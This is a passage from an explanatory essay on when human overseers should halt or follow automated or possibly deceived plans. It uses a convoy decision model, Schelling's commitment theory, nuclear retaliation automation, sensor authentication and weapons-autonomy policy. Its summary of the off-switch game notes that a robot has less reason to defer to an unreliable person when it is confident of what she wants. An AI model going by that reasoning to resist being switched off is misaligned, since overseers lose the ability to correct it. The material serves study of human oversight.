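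The groups were badly matched in experience, with the attacked pilots averaging about 6,060 flying hours and the others about 950. Inexperience therefore can't explain why the attacked group failed more often, but it may explain some of the failures after false warnings, all of which happened in the less experienced group. The statistical test for the attack also treated two approaches by the same pilot as though they came from different pilots, which makes the result look somewhat firmer than it is.

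### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. It leads to errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow a machine that is wrong. The over-reliant officers in the ground-vehicle missions made errors of omission. Complacency is the related habit of no longer checking a machine that has usually been right.

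In the drift-diffusion model, a biased commander's total starts nearer the boundary for complying. If the convoy commander has a boundary of 3 but starts halfway to complying, the effect is the same as treating a 10% suspicion as 2.4%. The chance of missing a manipulated plan rises from 5% to 22%, while the chance of halting a sound one falls from 5% to about 1%. Such a commander looks decisive and rarely delays a convoy unnecessarily.

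American Patriot crews made errors of commission in the 2003 Iraq war without any enemy deception. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew believed it was heading for them. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

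The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. It had focused on generic threats instead of those they were likely to meet in Iraq. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

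The crew did more than obey a machine. They reasonably judged that the loss from not firing could be high, because a real missile could have killed them while they waited. But their training left them with a poor estimate of how likely a real missile was, and gave them no reason to expect that waiting would help. A short hold would have brought the evidence they needed. Anyone who concludes from studies of hesitation that crews should act faster needs to account for this case.

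### Why good automation weakens its supervisor

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the human part of the work harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. The operator then gets little practice before something goes wrong, when the process requires unusual actions and more skill than normal.

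An experienced operator can adjust a plant by hand with a few well-timed changes, but loses this skill after a long period of only watching. People also forget knowledge they don't use, and they hardly learn it in the first place without trying it out and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

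In the drift-diffusion model, losing skill lowers the drift, because the person learns less from the same reports. If the convoy commander's drift fell by half, he would take 114 minutes instead of 81 to reach a boundary of 3, and his chance of a mistake would rise from 5% to 18%. A superior would notice the slowness and might blame it on a lack of nerve instead of a loss of skill.

Part of the delay would also be useful. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has had no such preparation, so what looks like hesitation in the first minutes after an alarm may be the operator finding out what state the system is in.

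Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, writes that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can take over the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

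A supervisor can't check every decision made by a computer that works faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The supervisor can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, and an enemy who has altered a plan will try to keep it looking acceptable. Automatic control may also hide the damage for a while, because it compensates for a developing fault and the readings look normal until the fault is too large to correct.

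Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators if that is impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training should teach general problem-solving as well as fixed responses. Staging failures of the real system to keep operators alert is a bad idea, because they would stop trusting the system.

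Commanders need more practice as the automation gets better. If deterrence works and the enemy manipulates only about 0.6% of plans, a commander who sends one convoy a night will see a flag that marks a real ambush about once every six months. Most officers would have little chance to learn from experience what such a flag looks like.

### How blame moves the threshold

So far the commander has cared only about the supplies and the trucks. But a needless halt may also damage the commander's career or reputation. If that personal loss is 30, a needless halt now loses the commander 40 instead of 10, and the private halting threshold is

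40 / (40 + 100 − 10) ≈ 31%.

A flag on tonight's convoy puts the probability of manipulation at 27%. The commander lets the trucks go because the commander's own expected loss is about 27 from complying and about 32 from halting. The commander has judged the evidence correctly and is responding to an incentive that a superior created, though the superior might call this hesitation. A personal loss of about 23 is enough to cause this. The detector then makes no difference, because the commander complies whether or not it raises a flag.

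Blame for misses lowers the commander's private threshold for halting instead. If a miss loses the commander a further 100 personally, the threshold falls to 5%. Tonight's flag already justified a halt, so the lower threshold doesn't change that decision. But if the enemy triggers so many false alarms that a flag means only a 7% chance of manipulation, a commander who fears blame for a miss will still halt on every flag, even though ignoring them would lose less.

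| Personal loss to the commander | Private threshold | Response to a 27% suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Halt |
| 30 for a needless halt | 31% | Comply |
| 30 for any halt | 40% | Comply |
| 100 for a miss | 5% | Halt |
| 30 for a needless halt and 270 for a miss | 10% | Halt |

The 40% threshold applies when superiors can't tell a justified halt from a needless one, so the commander expects blame for every halt.

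In the last row, the two kinds of blame cancel out because a miss wastes nine times as much as a needless halt and the commander's personal losses are in the same proportion. Superiors would find this balance hard to keep, because everyone can see a late convoy but a successful deception may pass for bad luck. If they trace only one miss in five to the commander's decision, the expected personal loss from a miss falls from 270 to 54, and the threshold for halting rises to about 22%.

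Even balanced blame slows the commander down. With personal losses of 30 and 270, every mistake hurts the commander four times as much as before, so more checking seems worthwhile. For the commander whose suspicion stood at the threshold, the best private boundary rises from 2.6 to about 4.1, and the average decision time rises from 67 minutes to about two hours. If nobody blames the commander for the delay, the wait will be even longer. A superior who wants quicker decisions therefore has to reduce the blame for both kinds of honest mistake.

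## The case for binding the commander to the plan

A superior tired of slow decisions and needless halts could forbid the commander to stop any plan, or remove the means of stopping it. The trucks would then leave on time every night, even when a flag was raised. Over 1,000 convoys this loses 2,000, compared with 870 for halting on flags, so it is a bad policy on the figures used so far. But those figures rest on the assumptions that nobody knows more than the commander and that a halt harms only the commander's own convoy. They also leave out enemies whom a commander who cannot halt might deter.

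### An order to continue as evidence

Suppose the commander reports tonight's flag to headquarters, and headquarters orders the convoy to go without giving a reason. It may still have one. Perhaps an agent has reported that the ambush party is elsewhere, and nobody is allowed to tell the depot about the agent.

The commander should treat the order as evidence. Suppose that after hearing about the flag, headquarters would send 95% of sound convoys and 20% of manipulated ones. (These figures are invented, like the others for the convoy.) The order has a likelihood ratio of 20/95, or about 0.21, and lowers the probability of manipulation from 27% to about 7%. That is below the 10% threshold, so the commander should comply.

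*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to a robot that a person can switch off. The robot should take being switched off by the person as a sign that its planned action was a mistake. A power cut caused by lightning would not be such a sign, because lightning is just as likely when the plan is good as when it is bad.

An order to continue is weak evidence that the plan is sound if headquarters would have given it whether or not the enemy was deceiving it. A standing instruction from last month to "continue despite warnings" has a likelihood ratio of 1 for tonight's convoy. So does an order based on the planted report that misled the planners. Authenticating the order with a code doesn't solve this, because headquarters can be wrong even when the order is genuine.

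An order from headquarters to continue quickly becomes weaker evidence against manipulation as the chance that the enemy controls the line rises. If an enemy who is manipulating the plan has a 50% chance of controlling the line and sending "continue", the probability that the commander receives that order when the plan is manipulated rises from 20% to 60%. The order then lowers the commander's suspicion only from 27% to about 19%, which is still high enough that the commander should halt. The order is enough to justify continuing only if the chance of a compromised line is below about 11%.

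Headquarters may also know something about the losses at stake rather than the danger on the road. If the garrison is about to fall, as in the ammunition example, the threshold for halting is 82%, and the commander should send the trucks despite being just as suspicious as before. A commander benefits from asking which kind of reason is behind an order, because one who still expects an ambush can at least strengthen the escort.

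### Losses to other units

Suppose a second convoy is due to meet the first at a crossroads and share its escort. If the first stays in the depot, the second waits at the crossroads unprotected, at an expected loss of 20. Any halt then loses 30 instead of 10, so the probability of deception needed to justify halting rises from 10% to 30%. A commander who counts only the first convoy's trucks will halt when that probability is 27%, although following the plan has the lower expected loss for the whole force.

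The more people who can stop a joint plan, the more often one of them will. If ten commanders have independent detectors that each flag 5% of sound plans, about 40% of sound plans will be flagged by at least one detector, even when there is no enemy. If any of the ten can halt the whole operation, false alarms alone will often make it fail.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes two armed watchmen who patrol the same dark building. Each is safer from burglars if he is quick to shoot, but this endangers the other watchman. When each considers only his own safety, both shoot too readily, and both would gain from an enforceable agreement to be slower.

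Other units can also suffer when a commander complies. If the ambush party would then attack the second convoy, at a further loss of 100, continuing into the ambush loses 200 in total and the threshold for halting falls from 30% to 15%. A commander who puts the chance of an ambush at 27% should then halt after all. The risk to other units is a reason to tell the commander what depends on the convoy, so that the right threshold is clear. It justifies removing the choice only if secrecy or lack of time makes telling the commander impossible, or if the commander would ignore the risk.

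### Schelling on commitment

Schelling's main argument for binding oneself comes from bargaining, where "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. If the buyer only claims that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, with $5,000 forfeited if he does. Now the claim is true, and a seller who sees the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

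Threats have the same difficulty when carrying them out would hurt both sides. Once the adversary has ignored the threat, the side that made it gains nothing by carrying it out, and an adversary who foresees this won't take the threat seriously. Schelling therefore advises leaving as little room as possible for judgment or discretion. A commander's power to halt the plan at the last moment is the kind of loophole an adversary would count on.

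The adversary has to see the commitment while he can still give way. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop will get the right of way only if the other driver notices in time. If both drivers do this at the same time, they crash.

The case for binding also depends on what the adversary wants. A threat to run the plan deters an adversary who would prefer that it never ran. The enemy waiting to ambush the convoy wants the trucks to leave, so a public promise never to halt them would help him. Schelling's reasoning then favours binding the commander to halt, as the standing order to halt one convoy in three did.

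### Automated retaliation

Nuclear retaliation is a plan that an adversary badly wants to prevent, so it suits the argument for commitment much better than a convoy does. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, gives a simple condition for deterrence. If an attacker gains G when nobody retaliates and loses L when somebody does, an attack is worthwhile only if

probability of retaliation < G / (G + L).

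If retaliation would hurt an attacker 99 times as much as an unanswered attack would benefit him, a 1% chance of it is enough to deter him, provided he weighs average results and believes the 1% is real. Against such an attacker, a threat of nuclear retaliation hardly needs a commander who has no choice. Schelling likewise describes a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a crisis is frightening because false alarms, panic or misjudgment could start a war that neither government chose. But an attacker might doubt even the 1% chance because he expects to kill the only people who could order retaliation.

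The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, to make it harder for an attacker to prevent retaliation by killing the Soviet leaders. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the activated system watched for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory with radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was none, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who still had the final choice.

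War on the Rocks, a website on national security, reports that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin want the United States to have such a system. Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to appeal most to governments that doubt they could strike back after an attack. They add that a government afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them.

No government is known to have automated a threat in a crisis, so it is hard to learn from history whether doing so makes the threat more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain, first reported in the preprint *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there.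 In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, a computer would launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

| Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO acted | Support for acting anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher with the automated threat | Lower with the automated threat |
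| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher with the automated threat | Lower, but not significantly |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with the automated threat |

In the first experiment, 20% of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. Even so, 42% to 47% supported defying Putin, depending on the version. The second experiment is a stricter test because it removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision.

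The members of Parliament are the participants most like real decision-makers, and their answers don't fit the theory well. They were less willing to defy the automated threat but no more inclined to believe it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the members may have been less sure of their estimates for a computer or thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Each member also read both versions, in random order, so some may have reacted to the contrast between them.

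The experiments suggest only that automation can make some people more willing to back down. Participants were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, doubt about this would matter greatly. The experiments also tested a threat that protected an invasion, so a government that accepts the case for automated commitment has to expect aggressors to use automated threats too.

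In both surveys, the public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, by more than 13 points in the first, but the members of Parliament did not. Some governments have ruled out full automation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites an American defence law for 2025 that calls for keeping a human in the loop, and a late 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should never have authority to start a nuclear launch. Russia has made no similar pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

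### Unreliable warning and mutual fear

Automated retaliation is much more dangerous if it responds to a warning instead of an explosion. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) begins its analysis of this danger with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, or that the other is afraid of being shot.

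In Schelling's first model, mutual fear of surprise attack leads the two sides to choose war only if the initial danger is large enough. Each side has a known probability of attacking without good reason. If peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and suffering a surprise attack −0.5, then neither side chooses to attack while both probabilities are below 50%. If either is higher, both sides attack. Below that threshold, fear of the other side's fear adds no danger, because each side can work out that the initial danger is too small to make the other attack first.

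When both sides rely on imperfect warning systems, each side's fear increases the other's. A more sensitive system produces more false alarms, and a false alarm can lead one side to attack the other. If one side becomes more worried and makes its system more sensitive, the other is in greater danger and may do the same. Depending on the systems, this process either settles at a higher level of risk or continues until one side attacks.

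Suppose each side has a 1% chance of attacking for its own reasons and a 4% chance of attacking on a false alarm. The chance that neither attacks is about 90%. It would rise to 98% if both sides switched off their warning systems. In the symmetrical version of the model, this would leave both better off, provided that even a successful surprise attack is worth sufficiently less to them than peace. Neither will switch off its system alone, because the other could then attack by surprise.

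A machine that launches on warning will attack on a false alarm, and the adversary knows it. So a government that binds itself to such a machine may deter a deliberate attack but gives a frightened adversary more reason to strike first. Suppose the chance of a deliberate attack is 0.5% a year, automation would halve it, and an accidental launch would be as bad as the attack. Automation then does more harm than good if the machine launches by mistake more than once every 400 years on average.

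Schelling's remedy is to protect the weapons so that their owner can risk waiting. If each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground, an enemy needs about 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 to 100, about 800 to reduce a force of 400 to 100, and about 2,400 to reduce a force of 800 to 100. A government that expects to keep enough weapons after an attack has less reason to act on a warning that might be false and less need to bind a commander to act on it.

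### An enemy who knows what stops the commander

Discretion also gives an enemy someone to pressure. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm or locks, so a robber gains nothing by threatening the driver. Time locks protect bank staff in the same way, and some universities protect instructors from students who would press for a better grade by forbidding changes once a grade is recorded.

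In the convoy case, removing the commander's power to halt would prevent the enemy from provoking halts. But a commander who stops responding to flags once too many of them are false does just as well, and can still halt on better evidence.

Binding the commander to the plan protects against an enemy who wants it halted, but leaves the commander exposed to one who wants it to run. A time lock on a vault has the same limit, since it works against robbers who want the vault open but would help them if they wanted someone locked inside. When the commander doesn't know which outcome the enemy wants, a fixed rule is risky whether it requires continuing or halting.

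### The value of an override

An override is the power to halt a plan that would otherwise run. To measure its value, let U be the plan's value relative to halting, so that halting is worth 0. For the convoy, U is +10 if the plan is sound, because complying avoids the delay, and −90 if the enemy has manipulated it.

Someone who must choose in advance picks the option with the better average and gets max(E[U], 0), where E is the expected value. Someone who learns U first and then chooses correctly gets E[max(U, 0)], which is never lower because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0.

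At the 2% prior, committing in advance to comply is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90, or 8 per convoy. A flawless overseer, who halts only the unsound plans, would get 9.8, so the override adds 1.8. An overseer who sees only the detector's flags and follows them gets about 9.1, a gain of about 1.1, which is most of that 1.8.

Now suppose the overseer learns the truth but makes the wrong choice with probability e, perhaps through panic or haste. The value becomes

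9.8(1 − e) − 1.8e = 9.8 − 11.6e.

This falls to 8 when e is about 16%. An overseer who is wrong more often than that does worse than a commander who always complies.

| Probability of manipulation | Best choice in advance | Value of that choice | Value with a flawless overseer | Error rate at which the advantage vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Comply | 9.5 | 9.95 | 4% |
| 2% | Comply | 8 | 9.8 | 16% |
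| 10% | Either | 0 | 9 | 50% |
| 27% | Halt | 0 | 7.3 | 23% |

An overseer needs to be most reliable when plans are nearly always sound, because there are many sound plans to halt by mistake and few manipulated ones to catch. At the 2% prior probability of manipulation, an overseer who catches every manipulated plan still does more harm than good if she halts more than about 18% of sound ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same comparison for a robot that is trying to serve a person but is unsure how much she would value an action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. If she always chooses correctly, letting her decide is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

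They then let the person err. She allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and β measures how unreliable she is. She makes more mistakes when little is at stake. A convoy overseer with a β of 10 would rarely make the more serious mistake, missing only about one ambush in 8,000, but she would halt 27% of sound convoys. On average, her decisions would be worth about 7.2, less than the 8 from always complying.

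If the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of letting the person decide is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override).

Here π(U) is the chance that she allows the action, π′(U) is how quickly that chance rises with U, and P(override) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and her choices follow the real value of the action. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. When her choices have nothing to do with U, the first term is zero, leaving only the loss. The paper's example is a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

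*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less reason to defer to an irrational person if it is very sure what that person wants. Planners can make the same calculation about a commander, but they may be confidently wrong. If they think 0.5% of plans are manipulated when the true figure is 2%, they would take the override away from a commander who errs 10% of the time, even though her override is worth keeping. A successful deception may have caused their false confidence.

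The table also treats the probability of manipulation as fixed, but an enemy with enough men would ambush every convoy if there were no override, giving each a value of −90. An overseer who was wrong 40% of the time would still halt 60% of the ambushed convoys, twice the rate needed to deter the enemy in the inspection game. With no ambushes, she would let 60% of the sound convoys run, for an average value of 6. If the enemy could never ambush more than one convoy in fifty, the average value with the same overseer would be only about 5.2, and binding her to the plan would be better.

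## Partial halts, tests and shared authority

An overseer who makes too many mistakes to hold a full override alone may still do well under a different arrangement. Her mistakes do less damage if she can order a partial halt, and she makes fewer of them if she can test a channel she doubts or if a colleague has to agree with her.

### Between complying and halting

Suppose the commander can also send the trucks in two groups, an hour apart, behind an armoured car. If the plan is sound, the delay to the second group loses 3. If there is an ambush, the enemy catches fewer trucks, and the loss is 40 instead of 100. With p as the probability of manipulation, the expected losses are:

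- comply: 100p
- partial halt: 3(1 − p) + 40p, or 3 + 37p
- halt: 10

The partial halt is the best choice when p is between 3/63 (about 5%) and 7/37 (about 19%). The commander should comply below that range and order a full halt above it. The partial halt helps most at the old threshold of 10%, where it loses 6.7 and complying or halting fully would each lose 10.

Several suspicions from earlier sections look different with this option available.

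| Situation | Probability of manipulation | Comply | Partial halt | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any flag | 2% | 2 | 3.7 | 10 |
| A flag, when the enemy triggers many false alarms | 7% | 7 | 5.6 | 10 |
| A flag, then an all-clear from the doubtful scout post | 18% | 18 | 9.5 | 10 |
| A flag from the original detector | 27% | 27 | 12.9 | 10 |

The biggest change is in the second row, where the enemy's false alarms had made the detector useless and the loss was 2,000 per thousand convoys. A partial halt on every flag reduces that loss to about 1,630.

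With the original detector, adding the option of a partial halt doesn't change the commander's decision, because a flag still justifies a full halt and a convoy without a flag has only about a 0.2% chance of being in danger. A partial halt is useful only if the evidence sometimes leaves the commander moderately suspicious and splitting up the trucks substantially reduces the harm from an ambush. If an ambush still caused a loss of more than 73 after the trucks had split up, splitting them would not be the best choice at any level of suspicion.

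A commander can also be tempted to use a partial halt as a compromise when the evidence favours one side. Splitting every convoy would lose 3,740 per thousand, nearly twice as much as letting them all run, and splitting tonight's flagged convoy would lose more than stopping it. A commander who fears blame may still prefer to split the convoy, because a compromise is easy to defend whatever happens.

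Milder responses were available in most of the real cases. Admiral Tovey wanted to turn convoy PQ 17 back for some hours instead of scattering it, and Hammar and Stadler's network defender revoked certificates before blocking the gateway. In the drone experiment by Kim and colleagues, pilots under a simulated cyber-attack chose among recovery options that traded repair quality against time lost from the mission.

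### Testing a channel with a challenge

The 18% suspicion remained because the commander didn't know whether the enemy controlled the scout post's radio. A commander can sometimes find out by testing the channel in a way that would draw a different response if the enemy controlled it. Leo Marks did this by ending a message with "HH", the German sign-off, which the supposed Dutch agent returned.

Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) apply the idea to machines in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*. Their method, PyCRA, protects active sensors, which send out energy and measure what comes back, as radar does. Passive sensors, such as thermometers, only measure the energy already around them.

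An attacker can beam a false magnetic or radio signal at a sensor, corrupting the measurement before any data exist. Encrypting the sensor's output doesn't help, because the output is already false. In one simulation of a car braking on ice, a false signal made the right rear wheel appear to turn more slowly than it did. This misled the anti-lock brakes, and the car skidded off the road.

PyCRA briefly switches off the sensor's own signal at random moments that an attacker can't predict. The sensor should then receive almost nothing, so if the reading stays up, someone else is supplying the signal. An attacker who knows the method can watch for the silence and stop transmitting too, but his equipment takes time to react, and the sensor can detect his signal in the meantime. A faster computer can't eliminate that delay, because physics sets a minimum for any device that senses or produces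 a signal.

The attacker's best hope is to react very quickly. Shoukry and colleagues published only the basic challenge in 2015. Their 2016 version adds a "confusion phase", in which the sensor's signal is so weak that it barely stands out from the noise. The attacker must then detect a small change in a noisy signal, which takes him longer. This is the commander's problem of quickest change detection with the roles reversed. If the attacker falls silent too early, he interrupts his own deception. The defender also loses some information, because a sensor measures badly or not at all while its signal is weak or off.

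Shoukry and colleagues demonstrated that PyCRA can detect false signals in magnetic sensors that measure rotation and reduce their effect on the readings. They also showed that it can detect eavesdropping on RFID tag readers. They expect the method to work for radar, ultrasound and optical sensors too, but these demonstrations didn't include them.

The guarantee also requires that the attacker have no access to the sensor's hardware or software, that the object being measured be genuine, and that the sensor take readings often enough. If the readings are too far apart, an attacker with fast equipment can stop transmitting between them without being detected. Passing a challenge does not rule out altered orders or an enemy who has learned the timetable.

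A convoy commander could challenge the scout post in a similar way. Suppose the depot fires one of ten flare patterns, chosen at random and visible only from the post, then asks the post which pattern it was. A post in friendly hands answers correctly 95% of the time, while an enemy using the captured radio from elsewhere has to guess and is right 10% of the time.

After the flag and the doubtful all-clear, a correct answer lowers the probability of manipulation from 18% to about 4%, about what it would be if the radio had never been in doubt, and the trucks can leave. A wrong answer raises it to about 78%. The test is worth up to about 4.5 to the commander, even with the partial halt available. But if the enemy has taken the post, he can see the flare as well as the scouts could, so a correct answer is no evidence against manipulation.

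### How many officers should have to agree

A second way to reduce mistakes is to require several people to agree. The condition for deterrence in the previous section came from Aambø, whose model is about allied states voting on whether to retaliate. The same arithmetic works for officers voting on a halt. If each of n officers independently votes to halt with probability a, and a halt needs k votes, then

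probability of a halt = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × aʲ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j officers from n. The commander works this out once for manipulated plans and once for sound ones, with a different a each time.

Suppose that three officers each detect 80% of manipulated plans and wrongly suspect 10% of sound ones.

| Votes needed | Manipulated plans halted | Sound plans halted | Expected loss per convoy |
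|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.2% | 27.1% | 2.87 |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% | 0.66 |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% | 1.09 |
| Nobody may halt | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |

One such officer deciding alone would lose 1.54 per convoy. Letting two more officers halt independently is therefore worse than leaving that power with one officer or giving it to nobody. If two of the three must vote to halt, the same officers do better than the detector, which loses 0.87.

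If one officer suspects a plan and the other two don't, their combined judgements have a likelihood ratio of about 0.4, so on balance they are evidence that the plan is sound. If two suspect it and one doesn't, the ratio is about 14, well above the 5.4 needed to justify a halt.

The stakes can change the rule. For the ammunition convoy, with its threshold of 82%, all three officers should have to agree to halt. A single vote would be enough only if a miss lost more than about 1,250 and a halt still lost 10.

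Aambø compared decision rules for an imaginary coalition of four states. A majority threshold usually gave the best balance between credible retaliation and accidental retaliation, and letting one state decide for everyone did worst. Equal votes did slightly better than votes weighted by capabilities such as intelligence gathering. Aambø scored the thresholds with Youden's J, which here is the chance of a justified action minus the chance of a mistaken one.

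Youden's J doesn't suit the convoy decision, because it ignores both the losses and how rare manipulation is. Letting any one officer halt the convoy scores higher (0.72) than requiring all three to agree (0.51), yet it leads to more than twice the losses. Ignoring losses is also a problem for decisions about retaliation, because an accidental nuclear strike is far worse than a late delivery.

#### Officers who read the same report

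All these figures depend on the officers judging independently. Aambø makes the same assumption but concedes that it is highly unlikely to hold in a real coalition, whose members share intelligence and talk to one another. All three officers may rely on the same report, in which case they reach the same conclusion and are no better than one officer.

| Chance that all three rely on the same report | One vote needed | Two votes needed | Three votes needed |
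|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.87 | 0.66 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 2.21 | 1.10 | 1.31 |
| 100% | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

Above a chance of about 24%, the officers with a two-vote rule do worse than the detector alone. A superior can protect the gain by giving the officers different sources where possible and having each write down a judgement before they confer. Written votes also preserve the kind of disagreement that Israel's leaders never saw in October 1973.

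Requiring two votes to halt also limits what the enemy can achieve by bribing or deceiving one officer. If one vote is enough and that officer always votes to halt, no convoy leaves and the loss is 10 per convoy. If two votes are needed, the loss is about 2.1, slightly more than if nobody could halt. If the officer never votes to halt, a unanimity rule can never stop a convoy and the loss is 2.0, compared with 0.95 under the two-vote rule. The two-vote rule is therefore safer when nobody knows whether the enemy wants the convoys to halt or to leave.

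Keeping three officers on watch every night uses a lot of people. One on duty may be enough, if she orders a hold and wakes the other two when she is suspicious. The convoy stays in the depot if at least one of them agrees with her. If each hold adds 1 to the loss, the expected loss is about 0.92 per convoy. That is worse than having all three on watch, but much better than the 1.54 from letting one officer decide alone.

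### When nobody answers

On some nights, neither colleague will answer the telephone as the point of no return approaches. The duty officer, judging alone, puts the probability of manipulation at about 14%. Somebody should decide in advance what happens in that case, because the trucks will leave by default.

At 14%, the expected loss is 14 from complying, 10 from halting and about 8 from the partial halt, so the convoy should leave in two groups. For the ammunition convoy, 14% is far below the threshold, so all the trucks should go. No single default suits every plan, because the right one depends on the losses and on how suspicious the person calling already is.

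An unanswered call may also be evidence of an ambush, because the enemy may have cut the line. Suppose calls go unanswered on 10% of ordinary nights but 30% of nights with an ambush. An unanswered call then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability of an ambush from 14% to about 33%, which justifies a full halt.

An enemy who knows the default can cut the line whenever the default suits him. If the trucks go when the line is silent, he can cut it before an ambush, and the commander loses 100. If they halt, he can cut it every night and keep the convoys in the depot at a loss of 10 each. A partial halt reduces those losses to 40 and 3, so it is a sensible default when the enemy can reach the line and his aim is unclear.

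If there is time, an unanswered question can go to someone more senior. *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, an article by ExecutiveGov, describes such a rule for approving American counter-drone equipment. If an approving authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify the office of the Secretary of War. A duty officer would need the same rule with a time limit measured in minutes.

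If the person overseeing an action doesn't respond, the action stops when that person is in the loop but goes ahead when they are only on the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions a move from keeping people in the loop to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the change comes, planners will have to write down what happens by default when no one responds, which they could previously leave unstated.

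#### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), makes stopping or waiting the default for weapons. It covers autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets by themselves once activated, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match what their commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

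In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense required weapons to end the engagement or "seek" such input. Read literally, this wording might have allowed a weapon to continue after sending a request that nobody answered, whereas "obtain", the 2023 wording, requires an answer. Scharre (2023), in a commentary on the new text, points out that the limits on area and other conditions are also new, since the older version mentioned only time. But he notes that the requirement for testing and training became softer, from having to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way to having to "provide sufficient confidence" that they would.

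This default applies when a weapon can't stay within its limits, and suspicion of deception doesn't trigger it. It wouldn't apply if an enemy lured a weapon into attacking the wrong target within the permitted time and area. Other parts of the directive address that danger indirectly by requiring testing against adversaries who adapt, protection against tampering, and clear procedures for operators to deactivate functions of the weapon. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, mines, cyber operations or anything that isn't a weapon system, so it wouldn't cover a supply convoy.

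The directive's wording may have changed since. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered it to be updated within 90 days, by early September, with annual reviews after that.

### Restarting after a halt: the Triton attack

A halt protects the plan only until somebody restarts it. In 2017, an intrusion that nobody recognised shut down the Petro Rabigh refinery and chemical complex in Saudi Arabia, which then restarted with the intruders still inside its network.

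The complex relied on safety controllers, computers that shut equipment down automatically when conditions become dangerous. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) gives the fullest timeline of the attack. The intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017, and around 29 May they used stolen credentials to reach an engineering workstation. On 2 June, their malware, later named Triton, accidentally tripped one safety controller, and the refinery stopped. Engineers blamed a mechanical failure and restarted the refinery after seven days.

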